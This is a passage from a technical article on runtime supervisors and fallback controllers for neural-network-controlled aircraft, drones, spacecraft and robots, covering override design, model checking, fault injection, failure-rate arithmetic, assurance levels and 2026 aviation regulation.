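- Limiting its force lets a person overpower the supervisor. An actuator can have a clutch that slips when the pilot pulls hard enough, but the required force must exceed what an unconscious body slumped on the controls would apply.
- Limiting its time returns control once the danger has passed. Auto GCAS ends its manoeuvre as soon as the jet will clear the ground.
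- Limiting its scope allows only certain actions in certain conditions. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, and it must not start one during landing or aerial refuelling.

Limiting how long an override lasts may achieve little on its own. FlightGlobal reports that the first nose-down command on Qantas flight 72 lasted less than two seconds, yet it threw almost everyone without a fastened seatbelt to the ceiling. A second, milder command followed nearly three minutes later. The later accidents involving MCAS, the automatic trim system on Boeing's 737 MAX, showed that designers also have to limit repeated overrides.

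Auto GCAS acts without asking the pilot, so it can save one who is unconscious, but a conscious pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off. Its requirements put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" last. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order seems odd for a collision-avoidance system but report that it was critical to the system's acceptance. The remaining weakness is that a conscious but disoriented pilot can override a correct recovery.

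A supervisor's off switch needs more care when the primary controller is a neural network. Turning off Auto GCAS leaves a trained pilot flying, but turning off the drone's supervisor would leave the network in control with nothing to check it, so an interlock should disconnect the network at the same time. Access to the override also needs protection, because anyone who can imitate the supervisor gains its authority. One of the simulated supervisors in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* represents a malicious actor who temporarily takes control.

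When there is a remote operator, designers can divide authority between the operator and the supervisor according to the risk. The system that Ancel and colleagues tested combines the chance of losing control of the drone with the chance of harming someone on the ground. If the chance of losing control is 50% or more, the system recommends landing, regardless of the risk to people on the ground. If the chance of losing control is below 1% but a crash would probably cause casualties, the system can refer the decision to the operator. If the control link is likely to fail, it recommends flying back or landing at a prepared site, because the operator may soon be unable to make decisions.

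A system with several supervisors also needs an order of priority among them. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that, like a human pilot, deals with the most critical danger first. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, it avoids the ground, even though it may then cross the geofence. An integrated supervisor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would take much more time and money to develop.

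## What takes over after the learned component is cut off

Disconnecting the learned component takes one switch, but designers must also ensure that whatever takes over can handle the situation the network has created, such as a drone 15 m from a fence and moving towards it at 10 m/s.

### Fail-safe and fail-functional machines

A machine is fail-safe if a failure leaves it in a safe state that it can hold without a working controller. A train whose brakes engage when the power fails is an example. A machine is fail-functional (many engineers say fail-operational) if it can keep performing its essential functions after a failure. An aircraft in flight has to be fail-functional.

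*Physical AI* (2026) points out that the correct fallback depends on the physical state at the moment of cutoff. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but not if it is pressing on someone's hand.

Many fallbacks only have to work until the machine reaches a state it can hold passively. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, the backup controller steers a spacecraft onto an elliptical path around the craft it was approaching. The spacecraft needs a working controller to reach that path, but can then drift along it without using fuel. Hovering, however, drains the battery, so *Physical AI* gives the fallback either a defined end or a limit on how long it may hold. If a drone has four minutes of battery left and needs one minute to land, it can hover for at most three.

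In a fail-functional machine, the fallback's reliability limits the safety of the whole design. Suppose an aircraft's supervisor trips once every 100 flight hours and the fallback fails in one in 1,000 takeovers. The fleet loses an aircraft every 100,000 flight hours on average, even if the supervisor never misses a danger. If nine out of ten trips are nuisance trips, eliminating them would cut the losses to one per million flight hours.

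The fallback also has to start if the supervisor crashes and cannot trigger it. *Physical AI* describes a permission lease that expires unless the supervisor renews it. A separate program on the machine, the executor, starts the fallback by the time the lease expires. The learned component's output cannot renew the lease. The executor also checks that each renewal is recent, in the right sequence and from the supervisor's current session, so an old message cannot extend the lease.

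The length of the lease involves the same trade-off as the wait for missed heartbeats. A 200 ms lease lets the fenced drone travel 2 m at 10 m/s before it begins its 12.5 m stop, so the supervisor should not renew the lease within 14.5 m of the fence. Any switching delay increases that distance.

### Limit, fall back, shut down

Designers often stage the response so that a small problem does not end the mission. The docking paper names four levels, from Plan A to Plan D:

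- Plan A is the primary controller.
- Plan B is a supervisor without a latch that corrects or replaces unsafe commands.
- Plan C hands over to the backup controller and latches until a stated condition holds. It is for cases where Plan B is faulty or insufficient, or where an operator wants to pause and investigate.
- Plan D acts at once to save the spacecraft. One example is "sun safe mode", in which the craft points its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth.

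The stages do not always run from mild to drastic. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot that can find no permitted action brakes first. If that does not solve the problem, it backs up to the last position where it had a permitted action, then searches more widely for a new plan, and as a last resort asks a person to drive it remotely. Braking can come first because the paper assumes that a verified braking manoeuvre is safe from every state in the robot's operating range.

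The same paper recommends that developers report how often a robot uses each step as well as how often it collides, because a robot that stops constantly may never hit anything but isn't very useful.

Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, built a two-layer supervisor for a 6,000 kg wheeled robot. Two neural networks, one for each side of the robot, convert the desired wheel speed into a motor speed. The supervisor calculates the error e, the difference between the actual and desired wheel speeds, and compares its size with two limits. In the test that combined both layers, the limits in metres per second, t seconds after the start, were

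ζ(t) = 0.02 + 0.02e^(−0.35t) and o(t) = 0.04 + 0.06e^(−0.03t).

Both limits start wide, because errors are larger when the robot starts moving, and then tighten. If the error reaches ζ, the lower layer replaces the networks with a robust adaptive controller, which adjusts to disturbances and has a proof of stability. This fallback is less accurate than the networks. A latch keeps it in control for the rest of the run, unlike the repayment rule that Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila published a year later. If the error reaches o, the higher layer stops the motor commands and ends the operation. If a sudden fault pushes the error past both limits at once, the robot shuts down without switching to the fallback.

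An earlier design had only the shutdown layer, which stopped the machine at every breach of a limit, whether or not the breach was dangerous (Heydari Shahna, 2025, *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance*, doctoral thesis). The added layer gives the machine a chance to recover and keep working until someone can repair it.

The team reported three runs:

1. The networks drove the robot around a circle of 6 m radius for 200 seconds and stayed within their limit.
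2. The adaptive controller drove the same circle. At 130 seconds the team raised the motor commands by 8% to simulate a disturbance, and the error stayed within the wider limit.
3. The full system drove an S-shaped path. At 82 seconds the team raised the commands by 15%, which pushed the networks' error past ζ. The supervisor switched to the adaptive controller, which recovered in about two seconds and drove less accurately for the rest of the 180 seconds. (The paper gives the switching time as 80.001 seconds, before the disturbance, which is presumably a misprint.)

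No run triggered the shutdown layer. In the third run, the left wheels were turning at only about 0.15 m/s, so a 15% rise in the motor command would add roughly 0.02 m/s, about equal to the lower limit and about half the higher one, which was then near 0.045 m/s. The test shows that the latch and the fallback work against a disturbance just large enough to require them.

Both limits also apply only to how well the wheels follow their commands. A robot that drove towards a person exactly as commanded would trip neither layer, so it would need another monitor for obstacles. A six-tonne machine on a slope also needs brakes that hold without power, because stopping the motor commands does not shut it down completely.

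### When fallbacks conflict

An aircraft that faces several dangers may need several fallbacks, which can require opposite manoeuvres. To address this problem, NASA worked with the Federal Aviation Administration and the US Department of Defense on the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), designed for both piloted and autonomous aircraft.

Hook and Skoog explain in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that EVAA has a separate monitor for each kind of danger, such as hitting the ground, hitting another aircraft or leaving the permitted airspace. They argue that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than one complex monitor. But with several monitors, the switch needs more than two positions, and the system needs a rule for choosing between requests.

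Each monitor requests a manoeuvre and reports the consequence at stake. A component called the "moral compass" selects the request with the most serious consequence, and another program translates that request into autopilot commands. The rules put human life above the vehicle and the vehicle above the mission.

Suppose a drone loses its engine over a town. It could glide on towards its target, land undamaged in a busy car park, or come down in an empty river. Continuing would serve the mission and landing in the car park would save the drone, but the ranking puts the river first because nobody is there to be hurt.

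Under a strict ranking, the supervisor would sacrifice the drone to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting someone. Mobility Engineering's *Autonomy Architecture Prevents Aviation Accidents* describes the moral compass as weighing the odds of safety, which suggests that probability also counts. Weighing probability is more sensible, but the choice then depends on risk estimates, which are harder to verify than a fixed order. The ranking also cannot settle a conflict between two threats to life, such as a hillside ahead and another aircraft above. Designers need a further rule for those cases, perhaps that the most imminent danger takes priority.

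EVAA also has an integrity manager that checks the system's health and whether its data are consistent. If integrity degrades, a second switch allows emergency operation, in which the safety monitors can still work.

The flight evidence for EVAA is limited. *NASA’s Traveler To Demo ‘Trustworthy’ UAS Autonomy* (2016) reports that an early version had flown on a small quadcopter, where a processor like one used in a Samsung smartphone ran ground-collision avoidance, a route planner and a program that managed the whole system. Norris and Warwick, in *NASA Tests ‘Moral Compass’ For Autonomous Aircraft*, later reported that NASA was finishing simulator tests and planned to fly EVAA on two HQ-90 drones. Hook and Skoog describe the HQ-90 installation but give no flight results.

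One of EVAA's fallbacks, its ground-collision system, has a much stronger record. Hook and Skoog credit the fighter-jet version with saving nine lives. That is good evidence for the recovery manoeuvre, but it provides little evidence of how well the moral compass chooses between manoeuvres.

### Switching against filtering

The docking paper compared switching with filtering in simulation. A spacecraft started 9.85 km from its target under an aggressive controller that did not account for the safety limits. The spacecraft's speed had to stay below 0.2 m/s plus about 0.0041 m/s for every metre of distance from the target, so the limit was 4.3 m/s at 1 km and 0.2 m/s at contact. Its speed in each direction also had to stay below 10 m/s.

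The team tried each method with two ways of finding the safe set. One used a formula worked out in advance, and the other simulated the backup controller five seconds ahead. The computing times are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest design:

| Safe set | Intervention | Computing time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Switch | 1.00 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
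| Formula | Filter | 3.25 | Stepped in earlier and kept it off the limit |
| Simulation | Switch | 11.31 | Switched rapidly back and forth |
| Simulation | Filter | 13.33 | Looked the same as the other filter |

All four designs kept the spacecraft safe. Simulating the backup controller took far more computing time than filtering did. With a formula instead of simulation, the filter took more than three times as long as the switch, but with simulation it took only 18% longer. The paper recommends switching where processing power is scarce, and filtering for physical tests and operational use wherever the computer is powerful enough.

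### Blending on the X-62A

Guardrails, the system in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mixes the two commands instead of choosing between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback.

The fallback's share of control, λ, depends on h, the smallest safety margin that would remain if the fallback took over now. While h is positive, λ = e^(−βh), where the constant β sets how close to the edge of the safe set the fallback starts to matter. At the edge, h is zero, so λ is 1 and the fallback has full control.

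Suppose that β is 0.01 per foot, the pilot pushes the nose down with a command of 0.5 g, and the fallback commands 1.5 g:

| Margin (ft) | λ | Blended command (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The pilot feels a gradual push instead of a sudden loss of control. The method also needs less computation than a filter because it doesn't solve an optimisation problem or calculate how the margin changes with each part of the aircraft's state.

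A blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the pilot steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the average steers straight at it. The safety proof allows for unsafe blends because the fallback has full control before the aircraft can leave the safe set. But this requires the real aircraft to respond to the fallback as the model predicts.

The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. In 14 test points over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-load, altitude and position:

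- For g-load, the limits were 0.2 and 4 g, partly to avoid setting off the X-62A's own safety trips. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, and the measured load passed the limit by a fraction of a g.
- For altitude, the limits were 18,700 and 22,700 ft. The aircraft stayed between them, and λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control.
- For position, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards a geofence. With λ close to 1, the aircraft kept flying along the fence.

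The longest test combined a geofence, an altitude floor and g limits, and the pilot attacked them repeatedly for ten minutes.

The paper reports success on all 14 test points despite small g overshoots. The overshoots happened because Guardrails limited the commanded g, not the actual g, and the aircraft's actuator lag is more complicated than the lag in the model. If 4 g were a predefined bound in ASTM's sense, the overshoots would count as failures. The paper suggests adding a margin to the commanded limit or using a better actuator model.

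Blending did not entirely remove the back-and-forth behaviour of a switch. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, λ rose and fell and the aircraft bobbed gently. Giving the fallback a larger share near the floor would reduce this, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, a danger that none of the limits covered.

A learned controller may respond to Guardrails differently from the human pilot in these tests. A test pilot can feel the fallback pushing back and can stop a test that is going badly. A neural network may react to the blended commands in ways its training never covered, and it can change its commands many times a second. The proof allows for a wide range of primary controllers, but the flights checked the model with only one kind, a human pilot.

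### Handing over to a person

Many fallbacks end by giving control to a person, who needs time to take it. Suppose a drone operator takes two seconds to notice an alarm, five to understand the situation and three to decide and act. In those ten seconds, the fenced drone covers 100 m at 10 m/s. Braking takes another 12.5 m, so the alarm would have to sound 112.5 m from the fence. In a small flying area, the alarm would sound almost constantly. Long warnings suit slow problems such as a draining battery, but in a fast emergency the fallback has to act first and the person can take over afterwards.

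The fallback has to put the machine in a state it can hold for longer than a person needs to step in, as the Valkyrie's levelling manoeuvre does. The robot's sequence of fallbacks can leave the call for human help until last because the robot has already tried to brake to a safe stop.

An operator who has only been watching may not know why the supervisor tripped. The display should give the cause, what the fallback is doing now and how long it can continue. It should also show which controller is actually in command, since the Valkyrie's "autonomy mode" indication did not always do so. Blending makes this harder because control shifts gradually. A pilot can feel the change through the aircraft's motion, but a remote operator would need to see λ, or something like it, on a screen.

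Handing control from the fallback to the operator can cause an accident if their commands don't match. If the fallback is holding a hover at 60% throttle and the operator's lever is at zero, an immediate handover drops the drone. The supervisor can delay the handover until the lever roughly matches the fallback's throttle, or shift gradually from one command to the other over about a second.

The fallback should keep control until a person deliberately accepts it. If the fallback disconnects after a ten-second alarm, nobody may be flying the aircraft. If no one has accepted control by the end of the holding time, the fallback has to end the flight itself, for example by landing. The same applies if the radio link fails. NASA lists operation without a link among the uses EVAA is meant to make possible, and an uncrewed aircraft flying that way has no one to hand over to.

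## Showing that the supervisor can be trusted

An uncrewed aircraft without a radio link depends entirely on its supervisor and fallback, so engineers need evidence before take-off that both will work. No single method provides this evidence, because a proof can cover every case in a model but cannot find the model's errors, and a flight test uses the real machine but covers only a few cases.

### Hazards and requirements

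The work starts with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the machine could hurt someone and looks for the causes. Bowers and Thomas analysed the Valkyrie with a method called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which asks how each control action could be unsafe. For the fenced drone's trip, the answers might be:

- The supervisor doesn't trip, and the drone crosses the fence.
- The supervisor trips while the drone is beside a wall, and the fallback's retreat from the fence takes the drone into the wall.
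- The supervisor trips too late for the drone to stop.
- The supervisor returns control too soon, while the drone is still close to the fence.

Engineers turn each answer into a requirement they can test, such as a maximum time between the trip condition and the switch. In the wall example, they might require the fallback to have a map of obstacles. Nobody can prove that the requirements are complete, though. Every later check compares the design with those requirements, so a supervisor that causes a crash into the wall can pass every check if the team never thought of the wall.

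Engineers can also introduce errors when they translate requirements from words into formulas. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* gives the example of "maintain a safe distance", which has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context and the uncertainty. A large language model can draft the formula, but the draft may misstate the rule even if it is valid logic.

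People make similar mistakes. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) studies a published model of an airliner's flight controller. One requirement is that after a command to climb at 2.5 m/s, the climb rate must settle to within 5% of its final value in ten seconds. The final value is unknown until the simulation ends, so the team measured the 5% from the commanded value instead, and wrongly said that this only made the requirement stricter.

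That isn't always true. Suppose the aircraft settles at 2.6 m/s, an acceptable error, but is still climbing at 2.4 m/s after ten seconds. That rate is within 5% of the command but not of the final value, so the new formula can accept a flight that the original requirement rejects.

### Checking the state machine

Model checking automatically searches every state that a finite model can reach to see whether any breaks a requirement. For the fenced drone, one requirement is that it cannot go from locked out to learned control without a technician's reset. To check this, the engineer removes the reset from the list of events and collects every state that the drone can still reach from locked out.

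In the drone's table, only the reset leads out of that state, so the search ends immediately. But the table has no row for a loss of power, which restarts the supervisor in self-test from any state. The design stores the lock-out in permanent memory so that a restart cannot clear it. Suppose the programmer made the supervisor write to that memory one cycle after it enters the locked-out state. The model must then track both the state and the memory:

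| Step | New states | Event that leads there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Locked out, memory empty | Second trip |
| 1 | Locked out, lock-out stored | Supervisor writes to memory |
| 1 | Self-test, memory empty | Power fails before the write |
| 2 | Self-test, lock-out stored | Power fails after the write |
| 2 | Standby, memory empty | Drone is on the ground and every check passes |
| 3 | Learned control, memory empty | Operator presses consent |

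The last row breaks the requirement, and the model checker reports the path to it as a counterexample. That sequence could occur if the second trip came just as the drone hit the ground and the impact knocked the battery loose within 50 ms, a case a test team would be unlikely to try.

If the supervisor writes to memory before it enters the locked-out state, the search starts from "locked out, lock-out stored". A power failure leads to "self-test, lock-out stored", which leads back to "locked out, lock-out stored". The search finds no other states, and neither of these is "learned control", so no sequence of events, however long, can break the requirement. Ordinary testing cannot show this, because it covers only the sequences that someone ran.

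The repaired design still has a gap. Power can fail after the second trip condition occurs but before the write, while the supervisor is still in learned control. The drone was never locked out, so the requirement doesn't apply, and the operator can reconnect the network after the restart. A better design stores a mark when the network takes control and erases it only after an orderly handover, so that any interruption counts as a lock-out. The model checker could not have revealed the gap, because it checks the design only against the requirement that the engineer wrote.

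The number of states can also become unmanageable. The fenced drone's supervisor has at most 4,040 states, but two such supervisors can have over 16 million combined states. Adding one 32-bit counter multiplies this maximum by about 4.3 billion. Modern model checkers can handle large groups of states at once, but a small supervisor is still much easier to check.

A successful check applies only to the model, so engineers must also show that the program on the drone matches it. The model also treats "breach predicted" as a yes or no, so the check cannot show that the prediction comes early enough to stop a moving drone.

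### A proof that treats the network as a black box

In 2024, Slagel and colleagues at NASA published a proof rule that covers both the switching and the motion. They describe the machine as a hybrid program, which combines sudden changes, such as a switch, with continuous movement. They proved the rule in PVS, a theorem prover, which is software that checks every step of a proof. An engineer who wants to use the rule has to show three things:

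1. The system starts in a safe state. The monitored condition, such as being inside the fence, also holds at the start, or else the fallback could take over safely from there.
2. The machine stays safe while the learned component is in control and the monitor checks the condition at least every τ seconds. If the condition stops holding, the machine is in a state from which the fallback can take over.
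3. From every state in which the fallback might take over, it keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

Together these cover the whole operation: the start, the time under the learned component (including the delay before the monitor notices a problem) and the time under the fallback.

The proof treats the learned component as a black box throughout. The second step must hold for everything the component could do within stated physical limits, such as a maximum speed, so the proof does not depend on how the component chooses its commands.

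If the learned component may regain control, the engineer must also show that the fallback hands back control only when the monitored condition holds. A further rule proves that at least one possible run of the fallback gets the machine back to that condition, but not that every run does.

### How the proof sets a sampling rate

One of the NASA examples is a fixed-wing aircraft that an AI component may fly freely inside a circle. A warning ring surrounds the circle, and beyond the ring is a no-fly area. When the monitor detects that the aircraft has left the circle, the fallback turns it anticlockwise until it faces the centre and then flies it straight back. The proof needs a ring wide enough for the worst case:

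1. The aircraft might leave the circle just after the monitor has checked its position. At a top speed v, it can travel vτ before the next check.
2. If the aircraft turns at a rate ω, its turning circle has a radius of v/ω. The turn can take it outwards by at most the diameter of that circle, 2v/ω.
3. The ring must therefore be at least vτ + 2v/ω wide.

Suppose the top speed is 25 m/s and the turn rate is 0.25 radians (about 14°) per second, so the turning circle is 200 m across. If the airspace has room for a ring 210 m wide, 10 m is left for travel during the delay, so the monitor must check the position at least every 0.4 seconds. A 250 m ring would allow 2 seconds between checks, while a 200 m ring would leave no room for delay, so no sampling rate would be fast enough.

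The inner circle also has a minimum size, because if the centre lay inside the aircraft's turning circle, the aircraft could keep turning without ever facing the centre. With top speeds of 15 m/s east–west and 20 m/s north–south (the combined 25 m/s above), the inner circle's radius must exceed 280 m.

The model assumes that the monitor has the aircraft's exact position and speed at every check, that the aircraft never exceeds its top speed and turns at exactly the stated rate, that there is no wind, and that switching takes no time. It also ignores height. Small departures from these assumptions matter when the ring is only just wide enough. With a position error of up to 5 m, the monitor in the 210 m example would have to check every 0.2 seconds instead of every 0.4. If the aircraft turned at 0.24 radians per second instead of 0.25, the monitor would have to check about every 0.07 seconds.

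Attempting a proof can also expose unstated assumptions. In an example with one drone following another, Slagel and colleagues found that the proof needed an upper limit on the time between samples, equal to the drone's speed range divided by its braking rate.

Engineers should take the formulas for that example from the published proof files, not from the paper. The printed trip threshold leaves too little room, as an earlier calculation showed, and another printed condition compares a position with a time. These problems suggest that the printed formulas differ from the ones the theorem prover checked.

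### Fault injection

A proof that assumes accurate sensors does not show what happens when a sensor fails. In fault injection, engineers introduce failures deliberately and observe the result. Bozzano and colleagues used model checking to choose the failures for their simulated airliner:

1. The engineers listed the combinations of faults that the tests had to cover.
2. A model checker searched a simplified model of the aircraft for a scenario that produced each combination.
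3. The software ran each scenario in a more detailed simulation of the aircraft.
4. Automatically generated monitors checked each recorded flight against the requirements.

The simplified model affected only the choice of scenarios, so its approximations could not make a failed flight appear successful. The team tested noisy sensors and sensors whose readings gradually drifted towards zero. With one copy of each sensor, the results for a change of climb rate were:

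| Sensor fault | Requirements met | Requirements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | All four | None |
| Noise with 10 times the normal variance | Overshoot, rise time | Settling time, final error |
| Noise with 100 times the normal variance | Rise time | Settling time, final error, overshoot |
| Slow drift | Overshoot, rise time | Settling time, final error |
| Fast drift | Overshoot | Settling time, final error, rise time |

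The team then gave the aircraft three copies of each sensor and a majority vote among the copies. With one faulty copy in each group, the aircraft met all four requirements under the 10-times noise and under slow drift. Bozzano and colleagues expect this protection to fail when two or three copies are faulty, but they did not report those runs.

The printed voting rule also omits a case. It defines an output when all three readings agree, when none agree, or when exactly one pair agrees. If two readings agree when they differ by no more than 1, then readings of 10.0, 10.8 and 11.6 contain two agreeing pairs, and the rule gives no output. A reviewer would need to find out what the actual software does in this case.

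The study shows how to cover a list of faults systematically, but its own list was short and left out frozen readings and brief spikes like those on Qantas flight 72. The flight controller was also conventional, and all the tests were simulations. A more traditional testing method gave the same results for the aircraft with single sensors. This is reassuring about the two methods, but their agreement can't reveal errors in the aircraft model, because both used the same one.

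The number of fault combinations also grows quickly for a supervisor. With 20 possible faults, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If the team starts each fault or pair at 100 different moments, it needs 21,000 simulations, which is manageable. Adding the triples brings the total to 135,000.

Engineers can also inject faults into high-level commands. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, made a simulated car's planner skip required checkpoints, enter restricted zones or choose routes that used too much fuel. Each supervisor was tested on the same 108 runs. Three supervisors that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed its mission in 40% to 48% of runs, compared with 44% with no supervisor. Another supervisor, which also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission, raised the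 success rate to 73%. In a smaller test, with a neural network issuing the commands, the same supervisor raised the rate from 28% to 75%.

In all 30 runs that still failed with this supervisor, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission. Twenty-four of those runs also failed on driving safety. A better fallback would probably help more than detecting more bad commands, since the current one could do little more than slow down and stay in its lane. The results come from a simple driving simulator, so the percentages would probably differ on a real road.

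### Testing the real machine

Engineers usually start by connecting the real supervisor computer to a simulator. This reveals errors in the compiled program and its timing without risking the machine. Tests on the machine then add real sensors and actuators, vibration, and radio interference. These tests can expose errors in the model, such as the one that caused the X-62A's g overshoots.

A drone team can place a virtual fence 100 m inside the real one and try to fly the drone across it. If the supervisor fails to trip, the drone still has 100 m to stop. The trip limits have to be adjustable for this, which was a problem on the Valkyrie. The team should also test the manual cutoff for the network before relying on it in these flights.

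Even many successful trips cannot show that the miss rate is very low. By the same calculation as for failure-free flight hours, the team needs about 30,000 consecutive successes to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 50 trips a day, that takes 600 days. The trips would also have to resemble real emergencies, and a test pilot flying at a virtual fence in good weather covers only one kind of emergency.

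### How shared causes dominate the failure rate

A dangerous demand is a situation that will cause an accident unless the supervisor trips. Suppose the learned component causes 10^-3 of them per hour, or one every 1,000 hours, and the supervisor misses 1 in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the accident rate is

10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7 per hour.

A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year would have one such accident a century.

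Suppose that 1% of the demands come from a fault that also prevents the supervisor from detecting the problem, such as a frozen satellite receiver that it shares with the network. These demands alone cause 10^-3 × 0.01 = 10^-5 accidents per hour. The same fleet would have about one accident a year, a hundred times as many as before.

In general, if d is the rate of dangerous demands, m is the supervisor's ordinary miss rate and s is the share of demands whose cause also blinds the supervisor, then

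accident rate = d × [s + (1 − s) × m].

With d at 10^-3 per hour, this gives:

| Share of demands with a shared cause | Accidents per hour if the supervisor misses 1 in 10,000 | Accidents per hour if it misses 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^-7 | 1 × 10^-9 |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10^-7 | 1 × 10^-7 |
| 1% | 1 × 10^-5 | 1 × 10^-5 |

If 1% of failures come from shared causes, making the supervisor a hundred times more reliable has almost no benefit. The team would do better to give it a separate sensor. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a scoring method that typically attributes 1% to 10% of failures in redundant sensors to shared causes, so 1% is at the low end.

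Operating experience cannot easily show that the share is small, because confirming that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 demands without a shared cause, or 30 million hours at this demand rate. Fault injection can reveal that a shared cause exists, but not how often it will occur. Engineers therefore have to argue largely from the design, by tracing every sensor, power supply and piece of software that the supervisor shares with the learned component.

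The formula leaves out failures of the fallback. If the fallback failed in 1 of every 1,000 takeovers, those failures would add about 10^-6 accidents per hour, ten times the rate from missed trips when there are no shared causes.

### Assurance levels

Standards decide how much evidence a component needs by assigning it a level. DO-178C, the airborne software standard, has five, based on the worst effect that a software error could have on the aircraft:

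| Level | Worst effect | Number of objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and decision, and every condition's effect on its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No coverage requirement |

These levels set the amount of work, and do not claim any particular failure rate for the finished software. IEC 61508 also prescribes methods for developing software, but each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) comes with a target failure rate:

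| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The middle column applies to safety functions that the machine needs at most once a year, and the last column to those it needs more often. A machine that runs continuously and places 10^-3 demands per hour on its supervisor places about nine a year, so the last column applies.

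The main economic argument for a supervisor is that it lets engineers develop the learned component to a lower assurance level. In aviation, this is based on ARP4754, the guidelines for developing aircraft systems. If a catastrophe requires two independent functions to fail, engineers can develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. A design could therefore have a learned component at level C under a supervisor and fallback at level A. This is consistent with the strict rule from Nagarajan and colleagues for the parts that bound a learned function.

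The argument is sound only if the supervisor can catch every catastrophic error the learned component could make. If the supervisor can't recognise pedestrians, for example, the component still needs level A for that hazard. The two functions must also be independent, and the 1% example shows how much the argument depends on this.

The lower level also does not limit how often the learned component causes danger. If it caused one dangerous demand an hour instead of one every 1,000 hours, the accident rate in the independent case would rise from 10^-7 to 10^-4 per hour with the same supervisor. The safety case must also include evidence of the demand rate, which ordinary testing can provide because 10^-3 per hour is a modest target.

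### Where regulators stand in 2026

SAE International and EUROCAE, which develop aviation standards, are jointly drafting a standard for the learned component itself, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the drafting committee's presentation to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the limits of the first edition. The edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and developers cannot use it for a component that the safety assessment places above level C.

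That ceiling matches the level that ARP4754 could allow for a learned component under a level A supervisor. But the presentation does not discuss supervisors, so it doesn't show that the committee has endorsed this design. The first edition would also exclude a network like the Valkyrie's, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The committee plans to cover that method in a second edition.

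In August 2025, the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due by the end of June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing broader rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA published a new draft of its technical guidance. EASA says the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", including operations in which the human may be remote or absent part of the time.

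EASA (2026) summarised its position in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It states that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. The paper does not offer a lower assurance level to a learned component that has a supervisor. It does say that an AI tool used by aviation organisations on the ground may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output, but that the tool needs qualification if people rely on its output without that check. This principle would be harder to extend to an aircraft, because a supervisor checks whether the aircraft is in danger and does not verify every output.

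The FAA has worked more through individual projects than general rules. Applicants propose a specific use and agree with the agency on the evidence required. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes in service, from "learning" AI, which does, and calls for an incremental approach that uses industry standards. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies, although the agency may have some in preparation.

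Research for the FAA already extends beyond level C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops a safety argument for a level A machine-learning system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. The argument uses the Overarching Properties, an alternative to a fixed list of objectives. The developer has to show that the specification captures what people need, that the system meets it, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The report is not FAA policy. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published a month earlier, says that it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

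A company that wants to certify a supervised neural network in 2026 has to negotiate much of the argument with its regulator. It can use ASTM's standard for the supervisor's design and DO-178C for its software, but the standard for the network is unfinished. The company would probably have the best chance of approval with a network that no longer learns, a hazard that independent sensors can measure, and a fallback that regulators already know how to approve.

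## Aircraft and rockets

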